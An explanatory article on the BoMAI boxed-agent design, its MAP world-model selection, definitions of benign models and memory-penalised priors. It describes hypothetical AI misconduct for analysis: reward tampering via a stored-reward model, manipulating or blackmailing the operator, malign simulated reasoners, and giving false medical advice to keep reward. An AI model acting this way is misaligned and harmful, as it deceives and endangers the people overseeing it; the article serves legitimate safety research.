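# Memory-penalized priors and whether benign world-models eventually dominate

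## The boxed agent and the models it chooses between

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act so as to receive more of it. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a reinforcement learner that exists only as mathematics, because running it would require simulating the entire world and a great many alternatives. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) introduced it in response to the worry that a very capable reward-maximizer might do best by seizing control of whatever delivers its reward, then neutralizing anyone who could take that control back. The design confines the agent to a sealed room and counts only the reward that arrives before the door opens. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extended the work.

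The room alone does not guarantee safety, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It weighs an enormous collection of candidate programs and plans with whichever is currently the most probable. That program could be wrong about where reward comes from in a way that the agent's experience has not exposed, and the agent might then plan to influence the outside world. Safety therefore depends heavily on how much weight each program has before any data arrive. BoMAI's starting weights include an unusual penalty for memory use, and the open question is whether that penalty eventually leaves the agent with only harmless programs.

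### Weighing world-models

A world-model is a program that takes the agent's actions and gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that follow. A Bayesian agent begins with a countable class of them, meaning that one could number them first, second, third and so on, perhaps without end. Each has a prior weight greater than zero, and the weights sum to one. After every observation the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability which that model gave to what actually happened, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one again. The result is the posterior. In symbols, for a model ν with prior weight w(ν):

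$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(\text{history})}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(\text{history})}$$

Suppose an operator gives a reward of 1 or 0 after each of the agent's actions, and the agent has just two models. Coin always assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 1, and Generous always assigns 0.9. Coin starts with a weight of 0.8 and Generous with 0.2. The operator then gives a reward of 1 three times in a row.

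| Rewards seen | Weight of Coin | Weight of Generous |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Each reward favours Generous by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Three rewards favour it by a factor of about 5.8, which is enough to outweigh a prior that favoured Coin by four to one.

The four-to-one prior could have come from the lengths of the two programs. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2 to the power −L, so a program two bits longer than another starts with a quarter of its weight. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares two Python programs. One prints zeros for ever and takes two lines, while the other prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, which requires a counter and an inner loop. The first therefore has the larger prior, and someone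 who has seen ten zeros should think another zero more likely than a one. Neth also gives the two standard objections, that length depends on the programming language, so the switching program is shorter in some sufficiently odd languages, and that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent and the ancestor of BoMAI, applies this prior to reinforcement learning. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI treats simpler environments and reward functions as exponentially more likely and is also uncomputable. BoMAI's prior also favours simple programs, but it adds a penalty for the memory a program uses during an episode.

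### One model or all of them

An agent with posterior weights can average the predictions of all its models in proportion to their weights, which gives the Bayes mixture, or it can use only the model with the highest weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model. After three rewards in the example above, the mixture assigns a probability of about 0.74 to the next reward being 1. The MAP model is now Generous, so a MAP agent uses 0.9. One observation earlier, the MAP model was still Coin, and the same agent would have used 0.5.

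BoMAI plans with the MAP model, which it chooses again at the start of each episode. AIXI instead plans with the mixture. So do some designs that call on human mentors like BoMAI does, such as the one in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026).

The MAP method learns more slowly than the mixture. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, explains why using models that each predict one definite sequence. The MAP agent follows the most probable remaining model until that model makes a mistake, then discards it and moves to the next. If the true model is thousandth on the list, this can take 999 mistakes. The mixture works more like a weighted vote, so each mistake eliminates models holding at least half of the remaining weight. If the weights fall off as the inverse square of a model's place on the list, about 20 mistakes suffice. The gap remains when models give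 probabilities instead of certainties. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* shows that the error bounds for the single-model method are exponentially worse than those for the mixture and cannot be improved in general.

In exchange, BoMAI bases its plan on one program at a time, so one can ask whether that program is harmless. A mixture over a broad class always contains some unwanted programs, each with a small weight in every decision, and a proof would have to bound their combined influence.

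MAP prediction may be slow, but Hutter proved that if the model class is countable and contains the true model, the MAP model's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1. The convergence is in total variation, a strong sense that covers every event in the infinite future, not just the next observation. The theorem doesn't assume that the world is stable or repetitive. However, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever settle on the true model. Hutter describes cases in which the selection can switch forever between the true model and a rival whose predictions grow indistinguishable from it. For BoMAI, it matters which program makes the predictions, and the theorem leaves that open even though the predictions become accurate.

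### Actions taken and actions never tried

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. On-policy predictions are about the actions the agent's policy chooses, and off-policy predictions are about the others. Data give direct evidence only about on-policy predictions.

Suppose the agent in the example can press a left button or a right one, and has so far pressed only the left. Suppose also that a third model agrees with Generous about the left button but predicts a reward of 0 for the right. Each observation then multiplies both models' weights by the same number, so their ratio stays where the prior put it, however many times the agent presses the left button. If the third model is the shorter program, it keeps more weight than Generous, and an agent that plans with it will have no reason to press the right button and test its prediction.

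This is a general feature of such learners. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, with both mixture and single-model methods, the agent learns the value of its own actions but not of the counterfactual actions it never takes. It may therefore never discover that another policy would earn more in the true environment. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes does something other than what looks best. For a powerful agent in the real world, trying things at random is unsafe, and it isn't enough to learn from when some actions are irreversible, so BoMAI asks a person instead.

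### The room, the operator and the mentor

BoMAI runs in episodes, each with a fixed number of timesteps. At every timestep it outputs text of limited length. A human operator, shut in the room with the computer, reads the text on a screen and types back some text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator is there so that BoMAI can take on tasks that no program could grade, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that having a human in the loop is not a safety measure.

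The setup's safety depends on the door, which lets no information out of the room while it is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, every remaining timestep in the episode gets a reward of 0 and an empty observation before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator starts it and the door locks again. The authors sketch a construction in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outermost box to block radio signals. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

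The argument that BoMAI is harmless starts from its objective, which is only to maximize reward within the current episode. Its actions can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so power over the outside world would not increase the reward the agent is trying to maximize.

In some episodes a second person, the mentor, takes over and chooses every action. BoMAI does not know the mentor's policy in advance and keeps a separate set of weighted guesses about it. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

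$$p_{exp} = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\}$$

where η is a positive constant and the information gain measures how far BoMAI's weights, over world-models and over guesses about the mentor, would shift after watching the mentor for one episode. BoMAI therefore hands over control more readily when it stands to learn more.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. They use this to show that the sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes has a finite expected value. The expected number of episodes with the mentor in charge, among the first N, therefore grows no faster than the square root of N. The mentor may always be needed occasionally, but the fraction of episodes with the mentor in charge shrinks to zero.

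The safety argument depends on the first of two convergence theorems, which states that, with probability 1, the MAP model's predictions become accurate for the agent's own actions. The proof uses a hypothetical outside observer who sees every action, observation and reward, and whose candidate explanations match BoMAI's world-models one for one, with the same weights. Hutter's 2009 theorem applies directly to that observer. Because the mentor's episodes become rare, accuracy about the combined stream carries over to the episodes that BoMAI controls.

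The second theorem shows that the MAP model's predictions also become accurate for the mentor's actions, even though the mentor acts less and less often. Suppose the model's predictions of what would happen if the mentor took over stayed wrong by some fixed margin. The MAP model and the true model would then assign different probabilities to some outcome, and observing that outcome would noticeably shift the posterior weights. With probability 1, the true model's posterior weight stays above some positive value, so BoMAI would keep expecting to learn something from the mentor, and the exploration probability would keep returning to some level above zero. But the exploration probability falls to zero, so the error cannot persist.

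Together, the two results imply that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within a margin that shrinks to zero. The MAP model always predicts at least as much reward from BoMAI's plan as from the mentor's, and its predictions for both become accurate. Neither theorem covers actions that BoMAI avoids and the mentor would never take.

### Why the class has to be broad

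All of these results depend on what Cohen and colleagues call the Prior Support Assumption, which is that the class contains both the true model, written μ, and the mentor's real policy. This assumption is very demanding. BoMAI's observations come from a person who goes home between episodes, reads the news, talks to colleagues and returns with all of that in mind. A model that predicts this person perfectly under every possible sequence of actions has to represent much of the world. Nobody can write such a model down, so the designer can only choose a class so large that it almost certainly contains the truth. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of all computable functions.

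A class that large also contains programs that nobody would want an agent to plan with. The paper's example is a stored-reward model, in which the reward is whatever number the computer's memory later holds, not the number the operator gave. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two numbers agree, and the stored-reward model fits the whole record as well as the true model does. The two models differ only off-policy. An agent that plans with the stored-reward model might see a reason to trick the operator into starting some process, once outside, that ends up overwriting a memory cell. Ordinary experience can't count against this model, for the same reason that left-button presses never separated the two models in the earlier example, so only the prior can make it less probable than the true one.

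A stranger kind of unwanted program is a world-model that simulates a malign reasoner, a goal-directed agent that predicts well in order to influence whoever uses the predictions. The idea comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops it by listing programs that would all predict what a certain person types next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the entire universe from its beginning. The last simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a program that starts from a universe with very simple laws might incur only a small penalty, however long its inhabitants take to evolve. Those inhabitants could work out that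 someone elsewhere relies on such predictions, supply accurate ones for as long as it suited them, and then alter one when an important decision depended on it. How much weight such programs would carry is disputed. Until the altered prediction, though, they would predict as accurately as the true world-model, and if one of them had the highest posterior weight at the start of an episode, BoMAI would plan with it.

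## What makes a world-model benign

The sealed room leaves BoMAI with nothing to gain from the outside world, but it plans with a learned model that may not reflect this. Cohen and colleagues designed the prior to keep BoMAI from planning with models such as the stored-reward model, in which tampering with the computer's memory could raise the reward. To prove that the prior works, they needed a definition that separates those models from acceptable ones.

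### Two models that fit the same record

In a May 2019 version of their first paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote two programs in pseudocode. The first, the true model, simulates BoMAI's action and then the rest of the world until the simulated operator types an observation and a reward, which the program outputs. The second, the stored-reward model, keeps the simulation running for another year and outputs whatever the simulated computer's memory then holds for that timestep. This requires guessing the actions BoMAI will take during that year. When a guess is wrong, the program rewinds the simulation and continues from there with the real action.

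Suppose an episode consists of one action and one reward, and the stored-reward model reads the memory just before the next episode begins, not a year later. BoMAI can give a helpful answer, which the operator would reward with 0.8, or a manipulative answer that persuades the operator to start some process after leaving the room. The operator would find the manipulative answer less useful and reward it with 0.5, but the process has a 70% chance of overwriting the stored reward with a 1.

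| Answer | Reward from the operator | Expected reward, true model | Expected reward, stored-reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Manipulative | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 |

An agent gives the helpful answer if it plans with the true model and the manipulative one if it plans with the stored-reward model, as it would whenever the chance of a successful overwrite was above 60%. If BoMAI has only ever given helpful answers, both models have predicted 0.8 every time.

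In the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), an online post inviting criticism of the design, Christiano argued that the agent could act on the wrong model only finitely many times. Each attempt to corrupt the memory would create a situation in which the two models disagree, and each disagreement would lower the wrong model's weight. Cohen replied that the aim was a safety result that did not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. Also, if the tampering succeeded, the agent would later find the altered number in its own record, which would count as evidence *for* the stored-reward model. The 2021 proof excludes this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

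### Matching a model to the world

To define a benign world-model, Cohen and colleagues treat each model as a black box and compare its outputs with quantities in the real world, which have real causes. They point out that a benign model can't be defined directly as one whose rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause, because a model's output is a number computed by a program, and no event in the real operator's life causes it. They also can't rely on finding the part of the program that represents the outside world, because the program may contain nothing that a person would recognize as a state of the world. Their approach takes four definitions.

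A *real-world feature* is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world, though it may be undefined for some states. Two examples are the reward the operator has just typed and the reward stored in a certain memory cell. The definition does not specify exactly what a state of the world is.

A feature is *properly timed* if it has a value at some moment between each action and the next, whatever actions BoMAI takes. For such a feature, F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ is the first value it has after the action at timestep j of episode i.

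A world-model ν *models* a properly timed feature F if its rewards have the same probabilities as F under every possible sequence of actions. For every sequence α, every timestep and every possible reward x,

$$P_{\text{world}}\big(F_{(i,j)} = x \mid \alpha_{\le (i,j)}\big) = P_{\nu}\big(r_{(i,j)} = x \mid \alpha_{\le (i,j)}\big)$$

The left side is the probability that F would equal x in the real world if BoMAI took those actions. The right side is the probability that the program outputs x as the reward when it reads the same actions.

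Finally, a world-model is *benign* if it models some feature F such that the actions of episode i do not affect F's value in that episode through any outside event.

A benign model can still include outside events that affect rewards. For example, an operator who has had bad news may give lower rewards that day, and a benign model can account for this because the current episode's actions did not cause the news. It can also account for outside events that BoMAI caused in earlier episodes, such as an experiment that someone ran last month on its advice. The definition forbids only a causal chain that runs from an action, through the outside world, to a reward in the same episode.

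The true model is benign because it matches the reward that the operator types, and the operator types it in the locked room before anything can leave. The stored-reward model in the example is not benign. It matches the contents of the memory just before the next episode, and after the manipulative answer, those contents result from an outside process that the answer started, which the definition forbids. With the original delay of a year, the contents of the memory would not be a properly timed feature, since BoMAI would usually have acted again long before then, so the model would match no obvious feature. Cohen and colleagues allow for this case, noting that a non-benign model "may not model anything recognizable at all".

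### A feature made to order

These verdicts rest on the most obvious feature for each model. However, the definition only requires a model to match *some* permitted feature, so showing that a model is not benign means ruling out all of them. The definition also doesn't limit how contrived a feature can be. The construction below is not from the papers, but it follows from their wording.

Suppose that after each action some physical noise in the room, such as the jitter in an electronic component, produces a new random number U between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let F be 0.8 if the room's record shows that BoMAI gave the helpful answer. If the record shows the manipulative answer, let F be 1 when U is below 0.7, and 0.5 otherwise. F has the same probabilities as the stored-reward model's output for both answers. F depends on BoMAI's action and the noise, both inside the room,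 and no outside event influences it. The stored-reward model therefore counts as benign.

The same construction works for any world-model. Given a sequence of actions, the model assigns each possible reward a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments with those lengths and let F be the reward whose segment contains U, then F matches the model at every timestep, as long as the room holds an intact record of past actions. Read literally, the definition therefore makes every world-model benign, and the theorem that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models is trivially true. The 2019 definition has the same form and the same problem.

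The contrived feature also breaks the link between a benign model and a safe agent. Cohen and colleagues observe that when a model matches a feature, maximizing reward in the model is the same as maximizing that feature in the real world. The contrived feature, F, has an expected value of 0.85 for the manipulative answer and 0.80 for the helpful one. An agent that maximized only F would give the manipulative answer, even though nothing outside the room ever affects F, because the rule that defines F includes the action's consequences as the number 0.7.

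Changing "some feature" to "every feature" would not solve the problem. Suppose that after the door opens, someone accurately copies the operator's last reward into a logbook outside. The logbook entry has the same probabilities as the reward, but it is an outside event that the episode caused. The true model also matches the entry, so it would no longer be benign. The definition must therefore restrict what counts as a feature.

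### Grue and the short English sentence

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" plainly means ordinary features. Its example is the reward provided to BoMAI since its last action, and its remark about models that match nothing recognizable would make no sense if every contrived function counted. It also acknowledges that making these definitions mathematically precise would be an enormous project, and says it matters only that someone could do it in principle.

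A commenter in the 2019 thread raised nearly the same problem by asking whether real-world features are "dense". If they are, there is always another feature arbitrarily close to the reward that the operator enters, and the commenter suspected that this would break one of the proof's assumptions. Cohen agreed that such features exist but disagreed that they broke the assumption, because it concerned only features that can be described in a short English sentence, and there are finitely many such sentences.

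In the 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues relied on the assumption that if a model was accurate enough about the actions taken, the only short description of what it did for those actions would be "simulating X", or a synonym. Here X was a real-world feature that had so far matched the operator's rewards. This assumption did not rule out a model that simulated X for the actions taken but did something entirely different for untried ones.

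This is a version of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support both descriptions equally. Yet they lead to opposite predictions about emeralds after t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that one can project onto new cases from those that one can't. That distinction is hard to define. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers several possible faults in "grue", including that it refers to a particular time and that it is not a natural property.

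The 2019 paper dealt with the puzzle by assumption. Its No Grue assumption stated that a program that runs noticeably different subroutines for different actions or at different times has a lower prior than one that uses a single one of those subroutines throughout. Two subroutines counted as similar if the same short English sentence described both, at least approximately, and contained no control flow ("if this, do that"). For instance, "how many people live there" describes both a function that takes cities and one that takes planets. The reasoning was that a program needs extra internal states to switch between jobs, and the prior penalized extra states.

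The same commenter doubted that any universal machine, the counterpart of a programming language, would satisfy the assumption in its original form. Cohen suggested a machine that translates each program into English and then uses the English to identify what to run. Cohen and colleagues dropped both the assumption and the short sentences when they adopted the memory penalty for the 2020 version. Their current definition of a feature contains no replacement.

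Restoring the short sentences would help only partly. It would exclude features that depend on a table listing a probability for every possible sequence of actions, because such a table has no short description. But the phrase "what the memory would probably hold by the next episode" is short, has no control flow, and picks out much the same contrived feature. The No Grue assumption also did not exclude the stored-reward model, which does the same thing for every action, so handling that model in 2019 required a separate argument about computing time.

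One could close this gap by also requiring that a feature be something an instrument could measure at the time, without anyone calculating what BoMAI's actions will lead to. The operator's keystrokes and the contents of a memory cell when someone reads it meet this condition, but a forecast of the cell's future contents doesn't. With both conditions, the true model is benign and the stored-reward model is not, as intended. However, neither condition has an exact form. What counts as a short description depends on the language, just as the length of a program does, and someone has to judge where measurement ends and calculation begins. The definition is still usable, but these judgements limit the precision of any theorem about it.

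### When the match is too strict

Restricting features to natural ones makes the definition too strict. Suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8137 and 0 otherwise, and a model rounds the probability to 0.81. An agent planning with this model has no more reason to influence the outside world than one planning with the true model. But the definition requires identical probabilities, so the model doesn't match the operator's reward. It's unlikely to match any other natural feature exactly either, so it counts as non-benign.

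Learning doesn't necessarily remove such models. According to the 2019 proof, only finitely many models ever reach the highest weight, so those that stay accurate enough must eventually be perfectly accurate about the actions taken. Even if that is right, a model could stay slightly wrong forever about actions that nobody takes. This matters because rounding often saves memory, while the later theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than the true model.

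An obvious repair is to let a model's expected reward at each timestep differ from the feature's by at most δ, whatever the actions. Over an episode of m timesteps, the model's estimate for any plan is then wrong by at most mδ. The model might overestimate the plan it ranks highest by that much and underestimate the best real plan by the same amount, so the agent loses at most 2mδ, which is negligible if δ is small enough.

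A small loss of reward can accompany a large effect on the world. Suppose two answers would each earn 0.8 from the operator, but the second would also set off some event outside. A model that predicts 0.8 for the first and 0.8001 for the second is well within any reasonable tolerance, yet an agent that plans with it will always choose the second. A model could also steer the agent by understating the reward of the alternatives. The strict definition excludes both this model and the harmless one that rounds. Telling them apart requires examining what the errors depend on as well as how large they are.

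In another respect, the match is too loose. It compares rewards one timestep at a time, given only the actions, and ignores what the agent has observed. Suppose the operator types a random letter, L or R, and then gives a reward of 1 if BoMAI repeats it and 0 otherwise. For any sequence of actions fixed in advance, the chance of a reward is one half, so a coin flip in the room is a matching feature. But an agent that reads the letter can get a reward of 1 every time, while no agent can make the coin land heads every time. Maximizing reward in the model is then quite different from maximizing the feature. To rule out such matches, the comparison would have to cover observations and rewards together. But if the model's observations are accurate, this wouldn't remove the contrived feature, which could also depend on the record of observations.

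### Benign, unambitious and harmless

Even a perfect version of the definition would not settle whether the agent is safe for the operator in the room. In the 2019 thread, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected to the word "benign" because an agent that met the definition would still manipulate the operator's mind into giving it the maximum reward, if it could. Cohen agreed that nothing guaranteed what would happen to the operator. The word was supposed to mean that the agent had no use for changing the outside world, and to suggest that it did not threaten humanity's existence.

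Wei Dai thought even this was too strong. An agent might talk the operator into a world view that justified giving it high rewards, and the operator might then spread that view outside, even though the agent didn't care whether it spread. Wei Dai put the probability that hypnosis or something like this persuasion would be the best way to earn reward above 90%, given long enough episodes and answers. Cohen replied that extreme side effects are unlikely when nothing selects for them, and compared the risk to that of the first nuclear reaction, when people were right to ask whether an unprecedented temperature would ignite the atmosphere. This reply is more convincing for a side effect that requires many unlikely steps than for an idea that spreads because it is persuasive, since an agent that depends on persuading its operator does select for persuasive ideas.

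The alternative "unambitious" eventually emerged from the thread, and Cohen changed the title to use it in May 2019. Cohen explained that the proof had shown the agent to be unambitious, but still suspected that it would also be benign in the ordinary sense. The papers kept "benign" as the technical term for a world-model and used "unambitious" for the agent. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "properly unambitious" because the sealed room makes influencing the outside world useless to it. It is actually unambitious only if the model it plans with reflects this, which a benign model is supposed to ensure.

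Neither word means harmless, as another of Wei Dai's examples shows without any exotic manipulation. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and nine timesteps remain, each likely to bring a reward of 0.8. If BoMAI answers correctly, the operator opens the door and the remaining rewards are all 0. BoMAI then forgoes an expected 7.2 in reward, so it does better by answering no. It can reach this conclusion with the true model and without any goal outside the room. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can grade without leaving.

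Cohen and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of blackmail. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens there. They thought the danger was limited because BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, and it is hard to threaten people with something they would have to start themselves. They also suggested offering departing operators an amnesia-inducing drug, to guard against their carrying out the threat unknowingly. They noted that BoMAI would be unambitious even while blackmailing someone.

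The definition also doesn't cover what happens inside the model. One commenter asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations that contain a great deal of suffering. Cohen replied that it wouldn't, and that someone would have to add a separate feature to prevent them.

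## A prior that charges for memory

Experience may never separate the true model from the stored-reward model, so the prior has to separate them. Program length does this poorly, because "stop when the operator types the reward" and "carry on, then read the memory" are about equally long instructions. The two programs differ more in how much computation they do, because the stored-reward model has to simulate events outside the room before it can output a reward, and the true model doesn't. Cohen and colleagues first tried to penalize the computing time this simulation takes, and later the memory.

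### Speed priors

The universal prior ignores running time. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes it by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) builds a prior on this idea. Its definition uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length L, up to i bits, runs for 2 to the power (i − L) steps. A program one bit longer therefore gets half as many steps, and the number of steps for every program doubles with each phase. The later the phase in which a program first has time to print a string, the less weight it adds to that string.

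*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that Schmidhuber's procedure gives a program of length L that takes t steps a weight of 2⁻²ᴸ/t, up to a constant factor. It proposes a variant with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/t, in which doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length.

Suppose programs A and B print the same string. A is 20 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. B is 35 bits long but takes 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand.

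| Prior | Weight of a program | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻ᴸ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ |
| Schmidhuber | 2⁻²ᴸ/t | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| Filan and colleagues | 2⁻ᴸ/t | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ |

Schmidhuber's prior still favours A, by about a thousand to one, because it counts length twice. The variant favours B by 32 to one. Under both priors, the strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. Slow programs also contribute vanishingly little if some much faster program fits the same data.

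Filan and colleagues proved that their variant predicts well if a polynomial-time computation can estimate the data's probabilities to within a constant factor. Its expected extra loss over a predictor that knows the true probabilities grows no faster than the square root of n log n, where n is the number of predictions. On deterministic data, it makes only a logarithmic number of errors. They also proved the deterministic result for Schmidhuber's prior, but left open how well that prior predicts random data. Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but not in polynomial time.

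These predictors average over all programs, whereas BoMAI plans with one. In both speed priors, t is the total time a program needs to print the data, so the program's weight shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Cohen explained in the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a mixture can predict well despite this. But the MAP method's guarantee requires the true model to have a fixed positive weight, and as far as Cohen could tell, the method doesn't work with a standard speed prior. BoMAI therefore needed a prior that penalized slow models but gave the true model a fixed positive weight.

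### Charging by the episode

The spring 2019 design did this by penalizing time per episode. It paired every program with every possible limit of ℓ steps per episode, and treated each pair as a separate world-model. It multiplied each model's weight by β to the power ℓ, where β was between 0 and 1. A program halted if its total steps exceeded ℓ times the number of episodes so far, plus a fixed reserve. Since ℓ stayed the same, the true model's penalty did not grow with the number of episodes.

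This penalty is much harsher than a speed prior's. In the speed prior variant that Filan and colleagues proposed, a running time of 10¹⁵ steps reduces prior weight as much as about 50 extra bits of length. Under this penalty, with β at 0.999, a limit of 10¹⁵ steps per episode reduces it as much as about 1.4 trillion extra bits.

Cohen and colleagues exempted steps that only read random bits. To produce an event with probability 1/3, for example, a program can flip two fair coins and try again whenever both land heads. No fixed number of flips is certain to be enough, so without the exemption a program with a step limit could only approximate such probabilities.

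The time penalty was not enough by itself to work against the stored-reward model. As long as that model predicts BoMAI's future actions correctly, its simulation of the coming year isn't wasted, because it would have to simulate those events for later episodes anyway. The design therefore added a random event that no program could predict. At the end of each episode, the operator went into an antechamber. Before leaving it, the operator had a fixed probability of being required to take a drug that causes retrograde amnesia. The program received the outcome as input, as if it were another action.

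The true model could put off simulating anything after the episode until the outcome was known. The stored-reward model had to simulate those events earlier to compute what the memory would hold, so it had to assume either that the operator would remember the episode or that he would not. When the assumption was wrong, it had to rewind, which added steps. A cleverer program could avoid rewinding if the amnesia made no difference to its simulation. But such a program would not represent the information that the operator carries out of the room, and Cohen and colleagues reasoned that this would make it benign.

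One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that the extra simulation was useless, since it might help predict the operator, who also thinks about the future. Cohen replied that some of the work could be useful, as long as a shorter computation could achieve the same thing. He had hoped to derive this from a general principle, that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but couldn't formalize it. The commenter suspected the principle was false in general, and imagined a fractal world in which every detail of one course of events turned up later inside another.

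### The lookup table

Christiano found a more basic problem. The penalty covered the steps a program took as it ran, but not the work of constructing the program. In the original design, the rest of the prior depended on the length of the shortest code that could write out the program's full description, and this code could run for any length of time without penalty.

Christiano supposed that simulating the intended physics takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode, a conservative figure since the simulation includes a human being. With β below 0.999, the time penalty divides that model's weight by at least e to the power 10¹². Christiano then described a rival that uses the same physics but only has to look up its predictions when it runs. The code that constructs the rival computes the predictions in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and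 stores them in a lookup table.

The table would have a short description despite its enormous size, because "run the physics and write down every answer" is a short instruction however many answers there are. The rival's description is longer than the original's only by a small constant plus the bits needed to specify N. These additions would have to reach about 10¹² bits for the time charge to matter. N can take few bits to specify, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions and the table can cover more episodes than necessary.

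Christiano therefore estimated that the slower model would win only once N exceeded BB(10¹²). BB is the busy beaver function, which gives roughly the largest number that a program of a given length can print before it stops. It grows faster than any computable function. The theorem about the infinite future still held, but the time penalty would have no effect within any number of episodes that an agent could actually run.

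Cohen agreed, recalling having thought about precomputed predictions but not having noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. The fix Cohen proposed was to charge for the construction as well. A description s would get the weight

$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-L(p)}\,\beta^{\,c\,T(p)}$$

where the sum covers every piece of code p that makes a universal machine U print s, L(p) is the code's length, T(p) is its running time, and c sets the price of a construction step. If there are A possible actions and m timesteps per episode, a table for d episodes needs an entry for each of Aᵐᵈ sequences of actions. Even a minuscule c, just above 1/Aᵐᵈ, would make this expensive. If the code could somehow predict BoMAI's actions and tabulate only those, c would have to be above 1/d.

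The May 2019 version adopted a simpler remedy, which *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* credits to Christiano's objection. It replaced description length with the number of internal states, S, in the Turing machine that runs the model. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a fixed list of rules, and its state determines which rules apply at each step. The weight became

$$w \propto \frac{\beta^{\ell}}{S^{2+\varepsilon}\,(c_1 S)^{c_2 S}}$$

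where ε is a small positive number, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the type of machine. There are (c₁S) to the power c₂S machines with S states, so this part of the formula divides a fixed amount of weight among them.

A machine with a built-in table needs about one state per entry, so this prior penalizes large tables heavily. Suppose both constants are 1 and BoMAI has 1,000 possible actions. The penalty for states then cancels Christiano's factor of e to the power 10¹² at about 40 billion states. A table for every sequence of three actions needs about a billion states, and a table for every sequence of four needs about a trillion, so the trick works for only three timesteps. A table that happened to contain only the actions BoMAI will take could last for up to 40 billion timesteps, which is still far fewer than BB(10¹²).

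### A machine with two phases

In the 2020 version, Cohen and colleagues replaced the time penalty with a memory penalty, which made the amnesia step unnecessary. Because the room is sealed, a correct model never needs to simulate the outside world during an episode, and they designed a machine with little memory for such simulation.

A Turing machine stores symbols in the cells of its tapes and has a head over one cell of each tape. At every step, the current state and the symbols under the heads determine what the machine writes, which heads it moves and which state comes next. BoMAI's machines have five tapes and follow different rules in the episode phase and the between-episode phase.

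| Tape | Contents | Episode phase | Between-episode phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tape | BoMAI's actions, read-only | Head advances one action at a time | Advancing the head ends the phase |
| Noise tape | Endless random bits, read-only | Available | Available |
| Output tape | Observations and rewards, write-only | Available | Head can't move or write |
| Bounded work tape | ℓ cells of working memory | Available | Available |
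| Unbounded work tape | Endless working memory | Head can't move | Available |

A machine starts in the between-episode phase, with a dummy action under the action head. When it is ready, it advances to the first real action, which begins the episode phase. It computes what happens next and writes bits on the output tape. When it advances to the following action, a fixed rule converts the bits written since the last advance into an observation and a reward. After m actions, the next attempt to advance returns the machine to the between-episode phase.

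Each run produces a series of observations and rewards, which can vary with the random bits. The world-model's probability for a series is the chance that the machine outputs it, given the actions. The conversion rule accepts every string of bits, so every machine defines some world-model, however useless. If a machine permanently stops advancing, the rule supplies rewards of 0 and a special observation that the operator cannot type, so the next real observation eliminates that model.

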